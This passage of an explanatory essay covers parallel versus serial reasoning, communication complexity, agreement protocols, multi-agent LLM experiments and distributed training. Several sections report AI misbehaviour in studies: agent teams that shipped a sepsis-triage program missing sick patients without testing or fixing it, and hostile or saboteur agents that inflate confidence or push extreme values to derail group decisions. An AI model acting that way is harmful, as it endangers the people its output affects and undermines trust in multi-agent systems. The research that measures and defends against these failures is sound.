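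Results on ordinary problems are mixed. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared independent attempts with successive revisions in five models, giving both methods the same number of tokens. Revision won 43 of 45 comparisons. Its largest win was on a competition with 30 mathematics problems, where it solved 23 and independent attempts solved 9. The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may have exaggerated this gap, because only revisions could continue unfinished work.

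*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference on 456 hard programming problems. With 160,000 tokens per problem, a chain of attempts, each correcting the last, solved 49%. Independent attempts solved 45% but finished sooner, because they could all run at once. The single chain levelled off near 55%, and sixteen chains together reached 61%, using 7.6 million tokens.

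In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found instead that parallel attempts did better on mathematics and coding tests, but they compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens. Models that saw their earlier answers thought less and often repeated the same mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted an identical wrong program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries at one problem. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't hurt performance, so longer inputs weren't the main cause of the gap. Parallel attempts also won at an equal budget of 16,000 tokens in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), beating two ways of making a model continue a single line of thought by about 22% and 47%.

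The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that part of a model's computation grows with the square of the text's length. That part is ten times as large for one line of thought of 160,000 tokens as for ten lines of 16,000. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by starting each revision with only the previous attempt and a criticism of it.

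A long line of thought seems to help when each step uses something learned in the step before, and to waste effort when the model only goes over its first answer again. None of these experiments measures how serial the problems are, because a different model might solve them in fewer steps.

### A better algorithm may shorten the chain

The same objection applies to Amdahl's law. The serial fraction belongs to an algorithm, and a mind can change its algorithm. Adding up the cargo weights of 1,024 ships one after another takes 1,023 additions, each of which must wait for the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs' totals, and so on, takes the same number of additions but only ten rounds, and the additions within a round can be done at the same time. A programmer who measured the first method and applied Amdahl's law would wrongly conclude that more workers couldn't help.

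The form of a model's reasoning can matter as much. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares written reasoning with loops that pass a model's internal state through the model's layers repeatedly. Written reasoning evaluates the calculations in a network one by one, while the loops can evaluate a whole layer of the network at once. A network of a million calculations in a thousand layers could take on the order of a million steps with written reasoning and a thousand with loops.

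So a mind with an observed serial fraction of 5% isn't limited to a twentyfold speedup if it can reorganize its work. If the P-completeness conjecture is true, some problems have a chain of steps that no reorganization can shorten to a power of log *n* with a feasible amount of hardware. The light-cone bound doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it limits the number of steps, and a cleverer method may need fewer.

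A mind can also shorten a chain by guessing. While the tanker reasoner waits for a report on the hull, it can prepare one plan for a sound hull and another for a cracked one, then discard the plan it doesn't need. But the number of plans doubles with every unanswered yes-or-no question, so ten questions would require 1,024 plans and 40 about a trillion. The reasoner would therefore have to prepare only for the most likely answers and start again when it guessed wrong.

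## How much the parts must tell each other: communication complexity

The tanker reasoner's hull reports are short, so the time they take to arrive is almost all travel time. With longer messages, the cable's capacity matters too. Suppose each half of the reasoner has one petabyte of memory, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and the cable carries a trillion bits a second. A single bit gets from Amsterdam to Sydney in an eighth of a second, but a copy of Amsterdam's whole memory takes more than two hours. How well the halves can think together therefore depends on how many bits they must exchange to answer a question that involves both memories.

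### Identical memories and shared items

Andrew Yao introduced a model of this problem in 1979. Two parties each have *n* bits and want to compute a function of both inputs. They send each other bits by rules they agreed on in advance, and each bit may depend on the sender's input and on everything sent so far. The function's communication complexity is the number of bits that the best set of rules needs for the hardest inputs. It is never more than *n* + 1, because one party can send its whole input and the other can reply with the one-bit answer. As Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, the parties have unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence can't lower the number of bits needed.

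Checking whether two *n*-bit memories are identical takes at least *n* bits of communication if the halves may never be wrong. Suppose *n* − 1 bits were enough. The conversation could then go at most 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways, but there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible memories. So there must be two different memories, *x* and *y*, for which the halves have the same conversation when both have *x* as when both have *y*. If Amsterdam has *x* and Sydney has *y*, Amsterdam sees at every turn what it would see if both had *x*, so it sends the same bits it would send then. Likewise, Sydney sends the same bits as if both had *y*. The conversation is therefore the same as when the memories match, and the halves wrongly conclude that they do. Theorists call the set of matching pairs a fooling set.

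If the halves accept a tiny risk of error, they can do the check with very few bits. Suppose they share a long random string of bits. Each half looks at the positions where the string has a 1 and notes whether its own memory has an odd or even number of 1s there. The results always match if the memories are identical, and differ half the time if they are not. With 40 random strings, Sydney sends 40 bits, and the chance of missing a difference is about one in a trillion, whatever the size of the memory. Without shared random strings, the halves need on the order of log *n* bits, which is still very few. If the check finds a difference, they can locate it by repeating the check on half of the memory, then a quarter, and so on. They would find a differing bit in a petabyte after about 53 comparisons, or 13 seconds.

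Checking whether two lists share an item is much harder. Suppose Amsterdam knows which of *n* ships have weak hulls, Sydney knows which are heading into a storm, and they want to know whether any ship is on both lists. This is the set disjointness problem. Its fooling set pairs each possible list with the list of all the other ships, so a method that never errs needs at least *n* bits. Randomness hardly helps, because Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and separately Razborov, proved in 1992 that the number of bits still grows in proportion to *n* even if the halves may be wrong a third of the time.

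So a mind can check with little communication that its halves remember the same things, but if they don't, it may have to send a large part of one memory to find out whether they have anything in common. For a million ships, the cable can carry both complete lists in two microseconds. The bound becomes a serious obstacle when *n*, the number of possible items, is close to the number of bits in the memory.

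### When fewer bits are enough

These bounds describe the hardest inputs. In Razborov's hard cases, each list contains a quarter of the ships, and the two lists have either one ship in common or none. Most other cases are easier. If Amsterdam's list has only 100 of a million ships, Amsterdam can send their numbers in about 2,000 bits. If each ship were placed on each list independently with probability one half, the lists would almost certainly overlap, so the halves could give that answer without communicating. Roughgarden notes that whenever the two lists are statistically independent, on the order of √*n* log *n* bits are enough. The hard cases require long, correlated lists. Two parts of one mind might well have such lists, since they observe the same world.

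The number of bits can also depend on which side sends first. Suppose Sydney needs one bit from a table of *n* bits that only Amsterdam has. If Amsterdam must send a single message without knowing which bit Sydney needs, the message has to be on the order of *n* bits long. If Sydney sends a request first, the request takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits and the answer takes one.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this with language models. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another had the error code to look up. With 64 tokens for their messages, the agents got all 100 cases right when the one with the code asked first, and 74 when the one with the manual sent as many entries as would fit. Compression removed this advantage, because a manual written in a compact code fitted into one message. But when one model received a complete manual of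 1,024 entries in this form, it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until it had more room to reason.

Approximation helps with some questions but not others. To find exactly how many different ships appear in their combined records, the halves need on the order of *n* bits. Roughgarden describes how to estimate that number to within a chosen percentage from a summary whose length grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of possible ships and records. Amsterdam can send its summary to Sydney, which updates it with its own records. No such shortcut exists for estimating the largest number of reports about any one ship. If each half has at most one report per ship, that number is 2 when the halves have a ship in common and 1 when they don't, so even a fairly rough estimate would solve the disjointness problem.

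### Cutting a computer in half

The same reasoning applies to a single machine. A computer's bisection bandwidth is the smallest total capacity of the links between its two halves, over all ways of dividing it equally. If a task requires the halves to exchange *I* bits and the links between them carry *B* bits a second, the task takes at least *I*/*B* seconds, however many processors there are.

In 1979 Clark Thompson used this argument to relate the area of a chip to its speed. A chip of area *A*, measured in squares one wire wide, can be cut in two along a line about √*A* long. At most about √*A* wires cross the line, so in *T* steps they carry at most about *T*√*A* bits. The task needs *I* bits to cross, which gives

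*AT*<sup>2</sup> ≥ *I*<sup>2</sup>,

up to a constant factor. A chip already at this limit needs four times the area to do the task in half the time. Sorting is a typical example, because half of the items may have to change sides.

Such tasks take longer on larger machines. If a cube-shaped computer doubles in width, it can hold eight times as much data, but a cut through the middle has only four times the area. Exchanging half of the data across that cut therefore takes twice as long. If the exchange takes one second in a cube 100 metres wide, it takes about 28 hours in a cube 10,000 km wide with the same density of memory and links. Light could cross the larger cube in about 33 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 28 hours is due to the links' limited capacity.

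A designer can avoid some of this traffic by choosing where to store the data. If the tanker reasoner keeps both facts about each ship at the same site, each half can check its own ships, and the halves then need to exchange only one bit to answer the question about weak hulls and storms. Thompson's bound applies only to tasks that need heavy traffic however the designer divides the input. A mind that knows which questions it will face can keep related memories together, but different questions may require different arrangements.

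Local memory can also replace some communication, as in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in large neural networks. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 × 10,000 numbers by the school method takes 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. A processor that fetches two numbers for each multiplication moves 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> numbers. If it has room for three blocks of 100 × 100 numbers, one from each matrix and one for the result, it can fetch two blocks, or 20,000 numbers, and use them for a million multiplications. It then moves only 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> numbers in total. Doubling the width of the blocks halves the traffic but takes four times the memory.

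Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that no order of the multiplications does much better than this. If local memory holds *M* numbers and the matrices are too big to fit in it, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method requires moving at least on the order of *n*<sup>3</sup>/√*M* numbers. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin extended the result in 2004 to *P* processors that divide the work. At least one processor must send or receive on the order of *n*<sup>3</sup>/(*P*√*M*) numbers, unless each has enough memory to keep most of what it needs.

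### Learning from data in many places

When parts of a mind are learning, they can often send summaries instead of their data. Suppose the part in Amsterdam has a million observations, each between 0 and 1, and needs to report their average. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimality guarantees for distributed statistical estimation*, show that about 20 bits are enough. More digits would add little, because the average is itself an uncertain estimate of the true mean.

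Duchi and colleagues consider *m* machines that each have a separate sample from the same *d*-dimensional bell curve and together estimate its centre. To be about as accurate as one computer with all the data, the machines must send a total number of bits that grows roughly as *d* × *m*. For a thousand machines and a million dimensions, that is on the order of a billion bits, although the answer takes only about ten million.

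Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2015) prove in *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems* that, to reach the best possible accuracy, the machines must send a number of bits that grows with all *d* dimensions, even if they know that almost all of the million numbers are zero and can exchange messages over many rounds. Their proof relies on how little a noisy sample reveals about the truth behind it. Suppose each bit of information about a machine's sample carries at most a thousandth of a bit about whether a hull is cracked. Then the machines need on the order of a thousand bits to answer that question with 75% reliability.

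In both of these results, every machine draws its data from the same source, so the need for communication doesn't come from differences between the machines. Such differences can increase the number of rounds. *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization* (Arjevani and Shamir, 2015) studies machines that each have a convex function, a bowl-shaped measure of error on their own data. Together they look for the point where the average error is lowest. In each round, every machine can broadcast vectors such as gradients, and between rounds it can do unlimited computation.

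Let *δ* measure how much the machines' functions differ, and let *λ* measure how sharply the bowls curve. For smooth functions, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as √(*δ*/*λ*) times the logarithm of the desired precision. When the functions have nothing in common, *δ* is about 1. If *δ* falls to 0.01, the bound falls to about a tenth of its previous value. If the functions are identical, the machines don't need to communicate, because any of them can find the answer alone.

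The result covers a broad class of algorithms but not all of them. It also doesn't cover data split among machines at random, because Arjevani and Shamir construct their hard cases differently. A random split makes *δ* shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per machine, and they cite a method that beats their bound in some such cases. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the gradients that real training clusters exchange, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem. It still suggests that a mind can learn in fewer rounds if it shuffles its experience among its parts than if each part learns only from its own surroundings.

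### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

Two reasoners who only want to agree may need to exchange little information. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two honest reasoners have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities, and update correctly on different evidence, their current estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long they would have to talk to reach agreement.

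Suppose the parts of a mind in Amsterdam and Sydney take turns announcing the probability that a hull is cracked, and each updates on what the other says. Aaronson proved that after at most 1/(*pε*<sup>2</sup>) messages, however large their memories are, their estimates differ by more than *ε* with probability at most *p*. If *ε* and *p* are both 0.1, a thousand messages are enough, and sending them takes about two minutes.

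The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate over all the situations the prior allows. This average never falls as the halves learn more, because new evidence spreads their estimates towards 0 and 1. While the chance of a gap larger than *ε* between their estimates is at least *p*, each message raises the average by more than *pε*<sup>2</sup>. The average can't exceed 1, so this can't continue for more than 1/(*pε*<sup>2</sup>) messages. A version with two-bit messages also works, though the upper bound on the number of messages is larger by a constant factor.

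Two reasoners can agree and still both be badly informed. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each puts the probability of a match at 50%, so they agree immediately, but if either sent one bit identifying its connector, the other would know the answer. In tests with more detailed orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the underlying facts gave it in all 60. Sharing only probabilities was enough when the agents had independent sensor readings about the same machine.

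Aaronson's result is therefore compatible with Yao's model. Aaronson notes that for a random function of two *n*-bit inputs, estimating the value to within 0.1 usually takes on the order of *n* bits. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that the usefulness of agreement decays exponentially as a task's communication complexity rises. It also finds that some assumptions that earlier work used to show that agreement is accurate already imply that the task needs only a constant number of bits. The parts of a distributed mind could thus agree quickly, but on a question that requires a lot of communication, their shared opinion might be little better than a guess.

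The guarantee also depends on the halves' shared prior, because *p* is the chance of failure that they expect. If that prior is badly wrong, they may fail to agree much more often. Aaronson conjectures that ensuring near agreement in every possible situation can require on the order of *n* bits. Each half must also know what evidence would have led the other to send each message.

Working that out can take far more time than sending the messages. Aaronson's method lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation by using random samples and a little added noise. Its running time doesn't depend on *n*, but it grows exponentially with 1/(*p*<sup>3</sup>*ε*<sup>6</sup>). Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, estimates that for two agents who need only come within 0.5 of each other half the time, the number of sampling and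 evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. That estimate is for one method, and others may need far fewer steps. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with weaker conditions that the parties can meet in a practical amount of time.

Nayebi also extends the theory to *N* agents and *M* tasks, without assuming a common prior. In the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of *MN*<sup>2</sup> log(1/*ε*) bits. For 100 modules that need to agree on 1,000 questions to within 1%, that is roughly 66 million bits, which a data centre can handle easily. But the number of messages that guarantees agreement includes a term *MN*<sup>2</sup>*D*, where *D* is the number of possible states of the world that matter to a question. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, which makes this term about 10<sup>16</sup> messages. Nayebi proves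 that one natural class of protocols requires communication proportional to *D* in the worst case when the agents' priors differ by a fixed amount.

Without a common prior, then, the amount of communication needed to reach agreement may again depend on how much there is to know. A mind assembled from separately trained models could face this problem. But copies of one model that go on to learn different things still have a common prior in Aaronson's sense, as long as each treats what it has learned since as evidence.

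## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can use teams of AI agents to test some of these results on systems whose parts can reason. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a code editor. Each agent has its own context, which is the text it can see while it works. It learns what the others are doing only from their messages or from shared files, so it is much like a node in the message-passing model. A team's performance also depends on how well someone has organized it.

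### Assigned work and chosen work

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five identical agents three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analyzing simulated data and drawing a picture with code. Each team ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 subtasks, each with its own test, and came in three versions. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain and the other 10 were independent. In the serial version, 16 depended on one another.

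In the first experiment, the researchers divided the subtasks among the agents in advance. They assumed that 90%, 50% and 20% of the work could be divided in the task's three versions, so Amdahl's law limits five agents to speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The measured speedups were in the predicted order. In the 90% version, though, the typical speedup over all team sizes was 2.19, significantly below the bound. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall. Claude's teams were not significantly below the bound, so dividing the work doesn't seem to make a shortfall unavoidable.

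In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated by message.

| Median result | Assigned work | Chosen work |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The typical self-organizing team had a speedup of 0.88, so it was slower than one agent working alone. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once and one silently erased the other's changes, which is called a lost update. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started on a function before the functions it needed existed. They spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a free agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached.

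Larger teams also used more tokens. On the serial version, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, for a speedup of 1.13. When agents chose their own work, token use rose with team size but speed didn't.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-organizing teams, because the researchers knew every dependency beforehand and did the other teams' planning for them. A mind would need time to work out such a plan, and on an unfamiliar problem it might not discover the dependencies until it was halfway through.

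### One budget for one agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct discussion. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt.

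On financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Most of this gain didn't depend on communication, because independent agents also improved on the single agent by 57%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Independent agents did worst, with a success rate of 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Over all tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

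Teams used up much of their budget on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team 44.3, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team. For *n* agents, the researchers fitted the number of turns as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. They conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little left to reason with. That conclusion depends on the fixed budget. A mind that adds hardware usually gets more computation to spend, as in Gustafson's law, so the experiment is better evidence about how to divide a given amount of thinking than about how large a team can be.

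Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on two of the benchmarks, but the 45% figure is a rough guide at best. On office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, debating teams still did slightly better, at 66.4%. The estimated tendency for extra agents to help less on easier tasks was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for all 260 combinations coming from only six benchmarks.

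### Experts and compromises

A team may fail to use the right answer even when one of its members has it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon, and the researchers gave one agent, the expert, NASA's reasoning about each item. The teams' rankings had 78.7% more error than the expert's. When the researchers told the teams who the expert was, the figure was 81.8%, so identifying the expert wasn't the main difficulty.

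In one discussion, the expert ranked a portable heater low because the crew was on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four. Compromising also gave some protection against sabotage, as an agent given the worst possible ranking and told to spoil the result did little damage. These tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, and newer models may defer to experts more readily.

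The researchers also tested stronger models on five sets of exam questions. They reported that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an imaginary judge who always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. The results are different when teams are compared with the best single model. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems answered correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told the expert | At least one member right |
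|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the researchers identified the expert from how well each model had done on that same problem, so these teams had information that no model working alone would have. Without that information, teams roughly matched the best model except on MATH-500, where they did much worse. Differences of a few points on 100 problems could easily be due to chance.

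### Nobody in charge of the whole

Parts with the same training and the same instructions can still produce a result that none of them would have chosen alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents could not meet both requirements, because catching 27 of those cases would bring the average to at least $1,445.

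With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and one to five points with two less capable models. But the gap didn't grow with capability on every task. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

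The researchers attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team wrote one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points. A language model judged these behaviours from transcripts with access to each program's final score, which may have strengthened the link between the behaviours and the scores. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

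Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any module, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15, apparently by making agents more cautious, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable fix on the recommender. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

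This suggests that copying the same values into every part of a distributed mind isn't enough, and that some part also has to look at the combined result and be able to change it. A team of nine could meet this organizational requirement with a few sentences of instructions.

### Agreement games

Several experiments in 2026 had language models play versions of the consensus problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a whole number between 0 and 50. All the agents had to agree on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds, and none had any reason to prefer one number to another. With no faulty agents, they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

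Theory doesn't explain these failures. Every message arrived on time, so a short program could win every game by having all the agents share their numbers once and take the smallest. Most failed games ran out of time, which resembles the endless run in the 1985 impossibility proof, but that proof assumes that messages can be delayed indefinitely and that a crash is possible. Mentioning in the instructions that traitors might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Real traitors lowered success further, mostly by causing more stalemates. They rarely got the group to accept a bad number.

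*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using the very small model Llama 3.2 3B. With two hostile agents, the group was well within the 3*f* + 1 limit, which allows five in a group of 17, but in one set of ten games the honest agents agreed only once. The researchers then added a filter that discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent saw them, and the honest agents agreed in all ten games. In a separate test without hostile agents, a filter that discarded six proposals from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%. The hostile agents always pushed towards the extremes, so an attacker who proposed more ordinary numbers might get past the filter.

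Discussion is easier to protect from hostile agents when a question has a correct answer, because agents can check each message on its merits. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), seven agents worked on 100 mathematics problems: four strong, two weak and one hostile. An earlier method gave more weight to agents that reported high confidence, and the hostile agent always reported complete confidence. When every agent could message every other, discussion under that method cut the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%. With a new method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the worst, the strong agents gained nothing from discussion, but their accuracy fell only to 78%, and the weak agents' accuracy rose from 26% to 34%.

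Newer models can do much better. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) put 36 agents in a network where all had to choose the same colour to be paid, but half would earn more for red and half for blue. Agents running on six open models agreed in 7.6% of 2,160 games. Agents running on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 71% of 180 games, though under a partly different set of conditions. They never agreed when the network consisted of nine tight groups of four and they couldn't send messages, but they agreed in 86% of games under the other conditions. They were quicker to give up their preferred colour when most of their neighbours had chosen the other. Parts of one mind wouldn't normally have competing payoffs, so they would probably find it easier to agree than the agents in this game did.

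### Trained teams and shared internal states

When a team fails in experiments like these, the cause may be poor organization. The researchers mostly used off-the-shelf models, each with a separate context and written instructions for cooperating. Adding a filter or appointing a safety lead prevented much of the failure without changing the models. The experiments didn't cut links or impose intercontinental delays, so they can't test the limits that come from distance. Their best evidence of a limit that better organization can't remove is the small speedup on serial tasks, since an agent can't use a result that doesn't exist yet. Even that evidence is qualified, because the researchers fixed the chain of subtasks in advance.

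The best team size also varies with the setup. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a coordinator for its Kimi K2.5 model that can start up to 100 helper agents, and the later K2.6 can use 300. The training rewarded success and gave additional rewards, which changed during training, for working in parallel and for finishing. Moonshot hasn't published the full method, and being able to run 300 agents doesn't prove that a smaller team would do worse.

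Training the coordinator seems to help. *E³-Orch* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator that plans a task in stages and assigns the steps to other models. It outperformed the alternatives across seven benchmarks and improved further when it had more models to choose from. But a coordinator can keep many agents busy without saving much time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more of its work in parallel than any other model, yet it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The time saved depended more on avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting than on running more work in parallel.

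Communicating through text may be part of the problem, because agents lose information and time when one writes out its reasoning and another reads it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling results might change if models shared internal states directly. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested such a method on nine benchmarks. Its teams produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast as otherwise similar teams that exchanged text.

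Sharing internal states can also improve the answers, but it requires far more bandwidth. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested agents on 65 problems in which each agent had only part of the evidence. Agents that exchanged text got 15 exactly right, while agents that passed on their key-value cache, the numbers a model stores about text it has already processed, got 22. The estimated time per problem fell from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds, but the agents transferred an average of 279 megabytes. Sending that much data over a link that carries a billion bits a second takes about 2.2 seconds, more than three times the time saved, so agents connected by such a link would finish sooner by exchanging text.

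## How training keeps one model coherent across thousands of chips

A developer may train one large language model on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, spread over several buildings. The run usually contains many copies of the model, and all of them hold exactly the same numbers after every step. This makes training nearly the opposite of running a team of agents with separate contexts, and it brings the system closer to having a single state than most machines of its size.

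### One step of training

Suppose four copies of a model train together, starting with identical parameters. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and computes its own gradient. The four gradients differ because the texts differ, so the copies must add them together before any copy changes its parameters.

The copies add their gradients together with an operation called all-reduce, which gives every copy the full sum. In one version with four copies, each copy cuts its gradient into quarters. The first copy receives the first quarter from each of the others and adds all four together, the second copy does the same with the second quarter, and so on. Each copy then sends its finished quarter to the other three. In total, each copy receives one and a half times the length of a gradient. With *N* copies the figure is 2(*N* − 1)/*N*, which stays below 2 however many copies there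 are.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that *N* GPUs passing partial sums to each other need at least 2(*N* − 1) messages to add up each number in the gradient and share the result. It takes at least *N* − 1 messages before any GPU can have the complete sum, and the other *N* − 1 GPUs must each still receive a message after that.

Every copy then makes the same change to the same parameters, so the four are identical again. No copy can begin the next step without the full sum, so the all-reduce is a synchronization barrier, a point that no node passes until all have reached it. As with Lamport's method for ordering events, one node that stops sending messages stalls all the others.

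### Four ways to divide the work

Using several copies in this way is called data parallelism. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers also divide each copy. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes three ways to do this, which differ mainly in how often the GPUs have to communicate.

| Method | What the GPUs divide | What they send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
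| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Intermediate results for each token | Whenever a token's data passes to the next group of layers |
| Expert parallelism | Alternative blocks within a layer, called experts | Intermediate results for the tokens that use each expert | At every layer that has experts |
| Tensor parallelism | Individual matrices | Partial results, which the GPUs must add up | After every one or two matrix multiplications |

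In a pipeline, later groups of layers must wait for earlier ones to finish. If a batch passes through eight groups in one piece, only one group works at a time. Cutting the batch into *m* smaller pieces lets several groups work at once, and with *P* groups, the fraction of time each group is idle falls to (*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*). With eight groups and 32 pieces, this is 18%. Newer schedules can remove almost all of the idle time.

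Large runs combine these methods. The training of Falcon-180B, for example, used 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline groups of eight GPUs, or 4,096 GPUs in all. Engineers put the GPUs that communicate most often closest together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Meta that spans several buildings. Latency between racks in the same zone is 7 times as high as within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one building, and the copies exchange only gradients across the longer links.

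### A trillion parameters per step

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each number in its gradient takes two bytes. In an all-reduce among many copies, each copy must receive about two trillion numbers, or four terabytes, at every step. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can receive about 200 billion of these numbers a second, so a copy with only one server's links would need 10 seconds. If the copy is spread over a thousand servers, each handles a thousandth of the gradient, and the exchange takes a hundredth of a second. For comparison, a normal step in Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds.

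This would be much harder for the tanker reasoner, whose cable carries a trillion bits a second each way. Even if Amsterdam and Sydney each add up their own gradients first, so that they exchange only one number per parameter, each must send the other two terabytes. At the cable's capacity that takes 16 seconds, and the travel time adds an eighth of a second. If the halves couldn't compute while they waited, a 20-second step would take about 36 seconds.

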